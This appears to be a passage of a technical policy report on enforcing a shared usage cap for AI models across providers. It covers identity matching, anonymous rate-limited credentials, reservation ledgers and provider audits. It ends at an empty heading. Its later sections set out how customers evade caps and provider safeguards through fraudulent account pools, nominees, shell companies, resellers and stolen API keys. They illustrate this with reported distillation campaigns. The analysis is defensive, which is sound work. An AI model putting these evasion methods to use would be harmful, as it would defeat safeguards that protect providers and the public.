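Matching records gets harder as more providers take part, since comparing every pair among twenty providers would take 190 separate comparisons. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a method that all parties run jointly to find items held by at least a chosen number of them. It could identify customers with accounts at three or more providers, for example. Its tests covered ten parties with up to 128 items each and five parties with up to 65,536 items each, far fewer than the number of customers a large provider has.

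These methods usually find only exact matches, so both providers need to hold the same identifier for O'Neill. They also reveal to each provider which of its customers buy from a rival, which is commercially sensitive. A dishonest provider could learn more by adding people who are not its customers to its list and seeing which ones match. *DP-PSI* makes the result less revealing by randomly leaving out some items and adding others. That may be acceptable in advertising, but in a registry each omitted customer would be a missed match.

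### One code per person

An identity issuer, such as a government agency, could avoid most of this work by giving each person one code for the AI registry. It might calculate the code from a national identity number, a secret key and the registry's name. O'Neill would then have the same code at every AI provider but a different one in a registry for another purpose. Nobody could link his records in the two registries from the codes alone.

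A perfect identifier has an m of 1 and a u of 0, so even 5 × 10¹⁴ comparisons would produce no coincidental matches. The issuer would still have to make sure that O'Neill did not already have a code under another name or document, but one organisation would do this once for each person, with better evidence than a typed form.

The main danger comes from the issuer, which knows who has each code. If it also obtained the registry's records, it could see how much AI every named person buys.

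### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove that danger. A personhood credential lets its holder prove to an online service that they are a real person, without revealing which one. The proposal aims mainly to stop people from using AI to run many fake accounts. It requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody can trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the services work together.

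The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not already enrolled, perhaps by examining a passport. The applicant's device creates a pair of linked keys, one public and one secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. To use a service, the holder gives a zero-knowledge proof that they have a secret key belonging to some public key on the list. The proof reveals nothing else.

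The device also calculates a code from the secret key and the name of the service. It produces the same code each time O'Neill returns to that service, so the service can count her use or ban her without learning her name. It produces a different code for another service, and nobody can connect the two.

If each AI provider counted as a separate service, this design would give O'Neill an unrelated code at each one, and a shared cap would not work. The registry could solve this by acting as one service for all the providers. The providers could then link her AI accounts to one another, but not to her name or her accounts elsewhere. This gives up part of the privacy that Adler and colleagues want, but nobody can keep a running total without knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

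Lost credentials are another difficulty, because a replacement has a new secret key and so produces a new code with a fresh allowance. The issuer can cancel the old credential only if it kept a record of whose it was, and keeping that record makes the system less private. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial answer. A registry could use credentials that last for one cap period and make anyone who loses theirs wait for the next period.

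### Several issuers, and companies

If three issuers each give O'Neill one credential and the registry accepts all three, she has three codes and can use 300 units under a cap of 100. Adler and colleagues recognise this problem but still prefer several issuers, because a single one could exclude people or abuse its power. Three accounts per person is much better than a hundred for their purpose, but letting a customer triple her allowance is a serious failure for a cap.

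The registry could cut the allowance to 33 units per credential, but this would penalise people who hold only one. Issuers could instead check with one another whether someone has already used an identity card, but that works only if they all rely on the same kind of document. The registry could also choose issuers whose members don't overlap, such as governments that each serve only their own residents, although some people have homes in two countries. Accepting only one issuer would be simplest, but about 850 million people have no official identity document, and an issuer that required one would shut them out.

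Personhood credentials also do not cover companies. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and their method depends on each human being able to enrol only once. But a business can register another company at any time. The registry could ask each company's main owner to present a credential, which would show that two companies had the same owner without naming that person. The registry would still have to check that whoever presented the credential was the real owner.

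### Government identity wallets in 2026

Large numbers of people are most likely to get a credential of this kind through a government wallet, an app that stores official documents and lets the holder prove facts from them. British Columbia has already built a "Person Credential" that Adler and colleagues consider especially relevant.

European Union law requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and requires certain private companies to accept the wallets a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). The wallets are meant for companies as well as people. They let users share only what a service needs, such as proof that they are over 18, without revealing their date of birth.

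Most EU countries are late with their digital identity wallets. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* said that Italy, France and Finland were the furthest along and that Sweden did not expect to release a wallet before 2028. On 2 December a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). These reports may use different definitions of a finished wallet, because the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

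It is also unclear how well the wallets will work with one another. At a testing event in late 2025, participants' systems passed 74 per cent of tests against each other but only 44 per cent against the EU's own reference software, as Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reported. A registry would need providers everywhere to read every country's wallet reliably.

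Germany plans to launch its digital identity wallet on 2 January 2027 without pseudonymous logins, the feature closest to giving each service its own code for a user. A study for the country's consumer federation warned that services could link a person's activity by comparing the signed credentials they receive, according to Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap*. An AI registry could match customers this way, but so could advertisers or anyone else who collected the credentials.

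Using a wallet is voluntary, and the law forbids services from disadvantaging people who choose not to. A registry in Europe would therefore also have to accept another proof of identity, and its operator would have to match the records of anyone who enrolled with both.

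## Keeping the running total

Once the registry has matched a customer's accounts, it has to add up their use while several providers serve that customer at once. If providers reported usage only at the end of each day, the total would usually be out of date. A customer using five providers, each at Anthropic's fourth-tier rate of 10 million input tokens a minute, could use 72 billion tokens before the first reports arrived.

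### Reserving before selling

Phone companies have a similar problem with prepaid accounts, where one balance may have to pay for a call and a data connection at the same time. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, 2019) sets out an internet standard for handling this. A central server holds the balance, and the network equipment requests credit from it before and during the service. The same method would have five steps for AI.

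1. Request. The provider asks the registry to reserve an amount, q, for the customer.
2. Check. The registry adds q to the customer's recorded use, U, and to the reservations still open, R. If U + R + q is no more than the cap, C, it records the reservation. Otherwise it refuses, or offers what is left.
3. Delivery. The provider serves the customer and meters the use.
4. Report. The provider tells the registry how much the customer actually used.
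5. Release. The registry adds that amount to U and closes the reservation, so the unused part is available again.

Suppose the cap is 100 units and a customer has used 90. Provider A reserves the last 10 for a coding job. When provider B asks for 10 a moment later, the registry rejects the request. The job uses only 4, so the total becomes 94 and the customer can buy the remaining 6 units from B.

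A provider rarely knows in advance how many tokens to reserve, because it can count the tokens in a question but not in an answer the model hasn't written yet. It could reserve enough for the longest answer it allows and release what it doesn't use seconds later. It could also reserve a larger block, such as 1 million tokens, and use it for many requests. Large blocks mean fewer messages to the registry, but they leave less of the customer's limit for other providers.

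### When two providers check at once

Suppose providers checked the balance without reserving anything. With 90 units used, two providers that check at the same moment both see 10 left. Each sells 10, and the customer reaches 110. Bertz warns that a balance check does not guarantee that the credit will still be there when the provider charges for the service.

If k sales rely on the same reading of the total, each can be as large as the amount left, so:

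excess ≤ (k − 1) × (C − U)

If two sales happen at once with 10 units left, they can exceed the limit by at most 10. The possible excess is largest at the start of a period, when U is 0. Ten simultaneous sales could then total 1,000 units, the same as if ten providers had separate limits. Capping each sale at m units keeps the excess below k × m, where k is the number of simultaneous sales. This number can exceed the number of providers because a customer can send one provider many requests at once.

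Reservations prevent this only if the registry checks the total and records the reservation in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, two requests could both pass the check before the registry records either reservation. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes a limiter for web services that avoids this problem by running both operations as one script inside the database.

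Guan also points out that a limit with a fixed reset time lets a customer use up to double the limit around the reset, as the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance would have done. A rolling window, which counts the last 30 days, avoids this but needs more memory. Guan's version stores a time for every request, which takes 800 megabytes for a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, compared with 16 megabytes for simple counters. An AI registry could instead store one figure per customer per day. At 8 bytes a figure, 30 days of figures for 50 million customers would take about 12 gigabytes.

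### Long-running agents and company accounts

An agent may work for hours or days, and nobody knows beforehand how many tokens it will use. A full attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, has a budget of 100 million tokens. If a customer's cap were also 100 million and a provider reserved the full budget at the start, the customer could not use any other provider until the agent finished.

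The provider could reserve small amounts as the agent works. In Bertz's standard, the server can give each grant an expiry time, after which the equipment has to report the use so far and request another grant. The server can also mark a grant as the last one, so the service can end in an orderly way. An AI provider could pass this warning on to the customer, because an agent that stops halfway through changing a company's database may do more damage than one that never started.

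If a phone session fails, Bertz's server returns the reserved credit to the account. A registry that did the same could return units the customer had already used. Keeping the reservation open until the provider has recovered its logs would be safer, although an honest customer might have to wait.

Agents can also start other agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes giving each agent an exclusive share of the budget in advance. Ten agents with a tenth of the budget each cannot exceed the total, even if they lose contact with one another.

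Company accounts have a similar problem because hundreds of programs may use one allowance. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) notes that limits can be inefficient when independent clients share a quota. Reservations can make this worse. Suppose 200 programs each try to reserve 1 unit but would use only 0.3 on average. Under a cap of 100, the registry refuses half of them, although all 200 would have used only 60 units. A company could avoid this by sending its requests through one gateway that reserves a block of units and shares it out as programs need it.

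### Three ways to keep the count

The registry could keep a central ledger, as in the five steps above. It could instead divide each customer's allowance among the providers in advance, or give the customer digital vouchers to spend at any provider. Cryptographers call these vouchers tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens a model reads and writes.

Database designers already keep a shared number within a limit by dividing the allowance among copies of the database. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a counter that starts at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 units to spend, so three copies can each hold the right to spend 10. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) explains that each copy can approve spending without contacting the others until its share runs out. It must then obtain rights from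 another copy or refuse further spending.

If a customer is limited to 100 units, five providers might each start with 20 of them. A customer who buys only from provider A would soon need the other 80. Unlike separate limits of 20, these shares can be moved between providers, but provider B has no commercial reason to give its share to a rival. The registry would therefore need the power to transfer unused shares. It could also base each customer's initial division on past purchases.

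| | Central ledger | Allowance divided in advance | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact, if providers reserve first and report honestly | Never exceeds the cap, but may refuse a customer who has units left elsewhere | Exact if providers check a shared list of spent vouchers before each sale; otherwise finds overuse later |
| Delay | One exchange with the registry per reservation | None until a share runs out | A check of the shared list, plus some computing for the customer and provider |
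| Privacy | The registry sees each customer's use at each provider | The registry sees the shares and any transfers | The registry need not know who spent a voucher |
| Outage | No new reservations without an emergency rule | Providers can sell the shares they hold | Providers must refuse vouchers or risk accepting them twice |

A registry could combine the first two designs by keeping a central ledger and letting each provider hold a small share of the limit for customers it serves often. Providers could then handle most requests without contacting the registry.

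### When the registry is down

A provider that can't reach the registry must either refuse the customer or sell without knowing the total. Bertz leaves this choice to the operator. Under one setting, the equipment ends the service if the server has not replied within about ten seconds, while other settings let the service continue.

Guan prefers to keep the service running and accept some errors in the count, which makes sense for a limiter that protects a website from overload. The choice is harder for a cap meant to prevent serious harm. If providers keep selling when the registry is down, an attacker has a reason to knock it offline, but if they stop, the same attack could cut off every hospital and business that relies on AI.

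*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* explains why better software cannot remove this conflict. Each unit one provider sells reduces what the other should sell, even when the connection between them fails. To stay within the limit, they have to either communicate or divide the allowance beforehand.

An emergency allowance would be a reasonable compromise. If each of 20 providers could sell each customer 1 unit a day while the registry is down, a customer could exceed the cap by at most 40 units in a two-day outage. Providers would record these sales and report them later, much as Bertz recommends sending usage records to a second server as a backup. The allowance could exclude the most capable models.

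### A credential that works n times

The central ledger gives its operator a record of how much AI each customer buys and from whom. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that enforces a limit without creating such a record. The holder can show it up to n times in each period. Nobody can link these uses to one another or to the holder, but exceeding the limit reveals the holder's identity.

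To enrol, the customer's device creates a secret key, x, and a matching public key, P = gˣ, where g is a number everyone knows. The device and the registry then together choose a random seed, s, which only the device learns. The registry signs x and s without seeing either. As with a personhood credential, each customer may enrol only once.

When the customer uses the credential for the i-th time in period t, the provider sends a random number, R. The device replies with a serial number, S, and a tag, E:

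S = fₛ(0, t, i)

E = P × fₛ(1, t, i)ᴿ

The function fₛ produces values that look random to anyone who does not know s. The device adds a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated S and E from a key and seed the registry had signed, and that i is between 0 and n − 1.

Each customer therefore has only n valid serial numbers per period, so any use beyond the nth must repeat one. A new period gives the customer n new serial numbers without another visit to the registry.

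Two uses with the same serial number expose the customer because the provider chooses a different R each time. The tag works like a point on a straight line that starts at the customer's identity. Using ordinary numbers, suppose the identity is 7 and the line rises by 3 for each step of R. One provider picks R = 2 and gets 13. Many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't reveal the identity. Another provider picks R = 5 and gets 22. The line rose by 9 over three steps, so its slope is 3 and it started at 7. The real scheme does the same with exponents. Dividing one tag by the other gives fₛ(1, t, i), and from that anyone can calculate P.

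Camenisch and colleagues greatly reduced the computation required. Exponentiation is the slow step in this kind of cryptography, and each use of their credential takes 35 somewhat complex exponentiations. An earlier scheme took 57 + 68k, where 2⁻ᵏ is the probability that a cheat succeeds. Keeping that probability to about one in a million requires a k of 20, and therefore 1,417 exponentiations.

### Applying the credential to an AI cap

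If each use of the credential covers 100,000 AI tokens, a cap of 100 million tokens allows 1,000 uses (n = 1,000). A customer who asks a short question would waste most of a use unless the provider credited the unused tokens toward later requests.

A customer can copy the credential and pass it on, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) notes of any digital credential. But the copy produces the same n serial numbers as the original, so the two share one allowance. This also means that an honest company could be exposed as a cheat if two of its servers used the same number by accident. Camenisch and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a set number of such accidents.

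The basic scheme detects overuse only after it happens. Camenisch and colleagues have every provider send the serial numbers and tags it accepts to a shared database. If five providers sent theirs only at night, a customer could spend the same 1,000 vouchers at each and get five times the cap in a day. The next morning, the registry would learn who did it, and with some additions to the scheme it could cancel the credential and trace the customer's other uses. That would deter a company with a reputation to protect, but not someone who enrolled with a stolen identity and needed only one day. To prevent overuse, providers have to check the shared database before each sale, and the database must check and record each serial number in one step, as the central ledger does.

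The registry cannot link a customer's vouchers even if it works with the providers, but a provider that checks identity documents already knows its customer. If providers compared their account records, they could add up the customer's purchases without the vouchers. The credential mainly protects customers' privacy from the registry's operator and from anyone who steals the registry's data.

### Privacy Pass and later designs

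Privacy Pass, first developed in 2018, is a simpler system that large companies already use. According to Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), Apple uses it to check that people are allowed to use its private AI and browsing services, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches.

The customer's device chooses a random number and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the device removes the disguise to get a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. The signed number is a voucher, which a website accepts if the signature is valid and nobody has used the number before. To enforce a limit, the issuer gives each customer a fixed quota of vouchers per period.

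Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) lists several drawbacks of using vouchers to limit traffic from AI agents. The issuer has to sign every voucher separately and can't cancel those it has issued. A customer also can't safely use the same voucher at several websites, because the websites could link the visits. That last restriction is an advantage for an AI cap, because each voucher is supposed to work only once across all providers.

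Two newer designs let the issuer sign once for many uses. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes ARC, a credential the customer can show up to a fixed number of times, with no way to link the showings. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) keep a hidden balance inside the credential. After each use, the provider issues a new credential with an updated balance, without learning that balance. ACT can also refund credit, so a provider could charge for the longest possible answer and then return what the customer did not use.

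Cloudflare measured these designs with credentials good for 1,000 uses. The table also includes VOPRF, a faster method of issuing single-use vouchers. The fourth column shows the checking time multiplied by 1,000, plus the issuing time.

| Design | Server time to issue | Server time to check one use | Total server time for 1,000 uses | Customer's message per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with Blind RSA | 2.69 ms per voucher | 0.037 ms | 2.7 s | 300 bytes |
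| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 0.099 ms per voucher | 0.057 ms | 0.16 s | 96 bytes |
| ARC | 1.35 ms once | 0.74 ms | 0.74 s | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms once | 1.79 ms | 1.8 s | 1,867 bytes |

None of these designs would take enough server time to matter much to an AI provider. If each use covers 100,000 AI tokens, even the slowest design needs under three seconds of server time for 100 million AI tokens.

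A customer can show an ARC credential up to its limit at each website, so a shared cap would require all the providers to count as one website, as with personhood credentials. ARC and ACT also require whoever checks a credential to hold the issuer's secret key. If competing providers had that key, any of them could presumably create extra credentials for its own customers. Versions that avoid this problem are less efficient. Blind RSA, an older method, may suit rival companies better because a provider needs only the issuer's public key to check a credential.

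ACT prevents a customer from spending the same balance at two providers at once, because each use has to finish before the next can start. But a company with hundreds of programs would have to make them take turns or divide its allowance among several credentials, whereas ARC allows simultaneous uses.

### The end of work on ARC

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, took up ARC in October 2025 on condition that it passed a review by cryptographers (IETF, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025, document history). The working group abandoned it nine months later. According to the draft's history, the group could not develop an attractive version whose uses quantum computers could not link to each other (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2026). Without that protection, someone could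 store today's records and use a quantum computer to link a customer's purchases years later.

Cryptographers have designed alternatives based on lattice mathematics, which they expect to withstand quantum computers. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) describes one that, like ARC, keeps a separate count for each service.

*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) instead uses secure hardware, keeping the count in a protected part of the server's processor that the server's owner cannot read. The customer sends an encrypted credential and counter. The protected program checks them and gives the owner only a one-time code, and the owner refuses any code it has seen before. One processor core handled about 13,900 checks a second, compared with 493 for ARC.

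At 100,000 checks a second, ARC would need about 203 cores and STAR about 7. Each ARC check took 2.03 milliseconds, almost three times as long as in Cloudflare's test, probably because Akama and colleagues used a version with an extra proof that the counter is within the limit. STAR is faster but requires trusting the chip maker, and its security analysis leaves out physical attacks on the processor.

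Akama and colleagues also describe a weakness in Privacy Pass. Customers have to collect new vouchers from time to time, often under their own names. If someone collects vouchers at 9:00 and a provider receives several at 9:01, the issuer and provider could guess that both batches belong to the same person. Collecting a month's vouchers at once would make this harder.

Mozilla's proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), comes closest to a shared cap because several websites can enforce one limit together. A company that already knows a user, such as a subscription service, vouches for that user without revealing the company's name. A "moderator" then issues the user a credential with a hidden balance, which works at every website the moderator serves. But a person with five subscriptions could get five endorsements. Personhood credentials would have the same problem if there were several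 issuers.

### What the registry loses when it cannot see

IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for identifying automated visitors to websites, states that anonymous access does not support lists of banned users or audits of their behaviour. A registry that used anonymous vouchers would have similar gaps. After an attack, investigators could not use it to find out where else the attacker had bought access. They would have to ask every provider to search its own records.

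The registry also could not correct its matching errors properly. If it discovered mid-month that two customers were the same company, it could cancel one credential, but it would not know how many vouchers the company had already used. A customer who believed a provider had taken too many vouchers would have to prove it from their own records, since the registry would have none.

Without names, each provider could still report how many customers used more than a given amount on its own service, but nobody could calculate how many exceeded that amount across all providers. The registry would need that second number to decide where to set the cap. A compromise would be to give ordinary customers anonymous vouchers and require a named account for anyone who wants a larger allowance.

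### Finding providers that undercount

Under a cap, a provider and its customer both gain from under-reporting use, because the provider can sell more and the customer can buy more. A receipt signed by both therefore proves little. Signed receipts are more reliable in ordinary billing, where the customer would object to being charged for more than they received.

Invoices are better evidence, since a provider wants payment for everything it sells. If it bills a customer for 100 million tokens and reports 60 million, an auditor with both records can see the difference. The provider could hide the difference by billing part of the sale as "consulting", so the auditor would also need the server logs.

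The auditor could choose customers at random, concentrating on the largest. Suppose a provider has 1,000 heavy customers and under-reports 10 of them. An audit of 200 would have about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with only about 18 per cent for an audit of 20.

Test purchases would catch providers that also falsify their logs. An auditor opens accounts under ordinary names, uses a known amount and checks whether the registry receives the same figure. If a provider under-reports usage on a random 5 per cent of its accounts, 50 test accounts have a 92 per cent chance of exposing it. But a dishonest provider would probably under-report only customers near the cap, so the test accounts would have to buy nearly that much. At $10,000 each, 50 accounts would cost $500,000.

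The registry can look for warning signs in its own data. If most providers report using 70 per cent of what they reserve and one reports 10 per cent, the registry should ask why. It could also compare a provider's total sales with its computing power. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100 chips could process roughly 3.9 trillion tokens a month with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A provider that reports far less may be undercounting, but its chips may instead be idle or running less efficiently, so this test would find only large discrepancies.

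Vouchers make it easier to audit a provider's total sales, because the provider should hold a spent voucher for every unit it has sold. An auditor can compare the two totals without knowing who the customers are. A shortage of vouchers would show that the provider had sold access outside the cap, but not who bought it.

Issuers can cheat too, by giving favoured customers extra vouchers. Mozilla suggests that websites could score issuers by combining encrypted reports, which would show how much abuse came through each issuer without identifying any user. That works for websites because they can recognise spam or an attack when it arrives. An AI provider can't tell an extra voucher from any other valid one, so an auditor would have to compare the number of vouchers each issuer has signed with the number of customers it has enrolled.

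## How customers get round the limit

A customer who wants more than the cap allows can open extra accounts, borrow someone else's name, buy through a reseller or steal access. Better identity checks, record matching and account security would make all four harder. The customer can also buy from a provider outside the registry, or run an open-weight model on its own chips. The registry's operator can do little about either, because nobody reports that use.

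### The price of one more identity

Suppose a customer wants D units a month and the cap is C. Each identity gets one allowance, so the customer needs about D/C identities. It already has its own. If each further one costs p, evasion costs about:

E = (D/C − 1) × p

A customer who wants 5,000 units under a cap of 100 needs 49 extra identities. At $20 each they cost $980, and at $2,000 each they cost $98,000. These prices are illustrative, but the lower one might apply where a provider asks for an email address and a phone number, and the higher one where it requires a passport that hasn't already been used to register and a live face scan that matches it.

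If 100 units of access cost $10,000, this customer pays $500,000 for 5,000 units. The false identities add 0.2 per cent to that bill at the lower price and about 20 per cent at the higher. An extra 20 per cent might deter a small business, particularly if the business also risks prosecution, but it would hardly deter a company that hopes to save years of research.

Providers can also raise the cost of evasion by finding and closing false accounts. If each false account uses only a fraction f of its allowance before the provider closes it, the cost rises from E to E/f. With f at one tenth, the customer needs 490 false identities, which cost $9,800 at $20 each or $980,000 at $2,000 each. Catching accounts early can raise the cost as much as a stricter check at sign-up does, and it burdens honest customers less. Lowering the cap also makes evasion more expensive, but it restricts every other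 customer too.

If the customer can get S units from sources outside the registry, it needs only D − S units from participating providers, so D − S replaces D in the formula. If S is 4,000, the customer needs nine extra identities instead of 49. If S is 4,900 or more, it needs none, and the price of an identity no longer matters.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Some of the most detailed figures on the use of multiple accounts come from distillation campaigns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these companies were evading a ban as well as any limit on quantity.

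The accounts averaged about 667 exchanges each, slightly more than an office worker has in a month when sending 30 messages every working day. Under a monthly cap of 100 million tokens per account, the average account would have reached the limit only if all its exchanges took place in one month and averaged 150,000 tokens each.

A cap on each company would have worked very differently. If each exchange used 5,000 tokens, MiniMax used 65 billion tokens, or 650 monthly allowances, and Moonshot used 170 allowances. DeepSeek used 7.5, so it could have stayed close to the cap by spreading its queries over six months.

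The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around the average. Anthropic traced Moonshot's exchanges to "hundreds" of accounts, which implies at least 3,400 per account on average. A cap per account would have been more likely to catch some of these accounts, but Moonshot could have avoided it by opening a few thousand more.

Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods and the identical patterns of requests they sent at coordinated times, not through identity documents. It attributed another campaign to Moonshot because technical data matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. A registry that received only names and totals would have none of this evidence. Each provider would have to find the linked accounts on its own service and tell the registry to count them as one customer.

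Later campaigns were larger. In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives further figures for Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi.

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
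|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Moonshot, requests relayed from its own customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |

At 5,000 tokens per exchange, only Alibaba's peak rate would take an account past 100 million tokens in a month. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

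The accused companies have said little, and none of the first three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. US officials later claimed that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the claims lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

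Anthropic's counts come from its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar charges in a joint advisory in September. China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP.

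According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said in the advisory that DeepSeek had drawn on models from four developers: four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of Grok. They also said that Chinese companies spread their requests across accounts, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that sell many developers' models together). This bears on the case for a shared total, because a cap at one developer would have missed most of that use even if the developer had linked every one of its accounts to the right customer.

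### Nominees and shell companies

A nominee is harder to catch than a false identity because the person is real. The passport is genuine, the face matches and the registry has no other record of the same person.

Nominees could also be cheap to hire. If the cap is 100 units and an ordinary customer uses two, that customer can lend out the other 98 without using AI any less. Fifty such customers could supply the 4,900 extra units that the customer in the earlier example wanted. A higher cap would leave ordinary customers with more unused access to sell.

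An organisation could pay people to sit through identity checks. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that did something similar. The studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps while claiming that the service was fully human, and it paid gig workers to make the live video calls that Claude could not.

Checks on sudden changes in use would catch some nominees. If 50 people who each used two units a month all reach 100 in the same week, and their requests come from the same computers, the provider has good reason to investigate. Penalties for lending an account would also help, because a nominee, unlike an invented person, has a real name and address. Shops that ration medicines face a similar problem when buyers send friends to the counter.

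Companies can act as nominees too. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax to set up a service reselling access to AI models. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded from this that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges with the models for training. A beneficial-owner check could have exposed the connection if the shell company had answered truthfully.

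### Resellers

Kirk (2026) investigated illicit resale in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, written for Okta, which sells login and identity software. Resellers discounted the standard subscription price, sometimes by 70 to 90 per cent. One of them, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users, according to part of its system that it accidentally exposed.

Many of these businesses run on free credits. Poison Claude collected $100 bonuses from Amazon Web Services and passed its customers' requests to Anthropic's models. Another reseller said it relied on credits for start-ups, which can reach $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google. In one month, Kirk also recorded over 105,000 attempts to sign up with an AI video company that offered free trials. They came from only 251 network addresses, an average of about 420 each.

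Free credits can make false identities profitable. If a false identity costs $20 and brings $100 of free access, the customer gains $80. The 49 extra identities in the earlier example would then bring a gain of $3,920, at least until the credits ran out. Providers could remove this incentive by giving credits only to customers who have passed a full identity check. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often.

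A reseller can hide many customers behind one account. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The registry would have recorded all this use as one customer's, and that hour, the most worrying, would have been a small part of the total. The September advisory describes a simpler version of the same problem. According to AP, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

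A reseller can also spread one customer's use over many accounts. One network that Anthropic found managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Suppose a reseller divides a company's 5,000 units equally among 500 accounts and adds 40 units from other people to each. Each account's total is then 50 units, half the cap.

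If the registry leaves the reseller's 500 accounts separate, each counts as a customer within the limit. Joining them produces a single customer with 25,000 units, five times what the company used. The reseller would then lose access, but so would everyone who bought from it, and the company's total would still be wrong. Even a network that seems to belong to one company may serve several. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

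Authorised resellers are easier to deal with because they could join the registry and report each of their own customers, under terms in the resale contract. An unauthorised reseller has no reason to cooperate, so the provider has to find it. Anthropic says that it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, and that it may demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale.

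A company can also get a model's outputs without having access to the model. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. The original requests would count against the allowances of the people who wrote them, so the registry would record no use by SenseTime, although it ended up with the same training data.

The reverse also happened, according to the same account. Moonshot sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from Kimi. Those customers were using a capped provider's model through an uncapped provider and had no way of knowing.

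### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals access to an account that has already passed its checks doesn't need an identity. The thief can use either an API key, which lets a program send requests, or a session token, which keeps a person logged in.

Kirk examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which criminals released in August 2026. The data included thousands of valid session tokens for AI and other technology companies, and dozens of valid API keys. One victim whose account was hijacked received a bill for $25,000. Another organisation incurred nearly $1 million in charges before it contained the fraud.

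When a thief uses a customer's stolen access key, the use counts towards the customer's total. If criminals stole a hospital's key and used up its allowance, every participating provider would refuse the hospital until somebody corrected the record. Without a shared registry, the hospital could switch to another provider the same day. The appeal process would need to resolve such cases within hours, and providers would need a way to separate the stolen use from the hospital's own.

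A cap also limits the damage from stolen credentials. A limit of $10,000 a month would have prevented the bill of nearly $1 million run up on that account in a few weeks. The protection is weaker for organisations with special allowances, whose credentials would also be the most valuable to steal.

Account security blocks this route better than another identity check would. Kirk recommends watching for tokens that turn up on unfamiliar devices, setting a spending limit on each key and restricting keys to known network addresses. A key that works only from the hospital's network is of little use to a thief elsewhere. Okta sells some of these protections, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who supplies them.

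### Splitting work between compute providers

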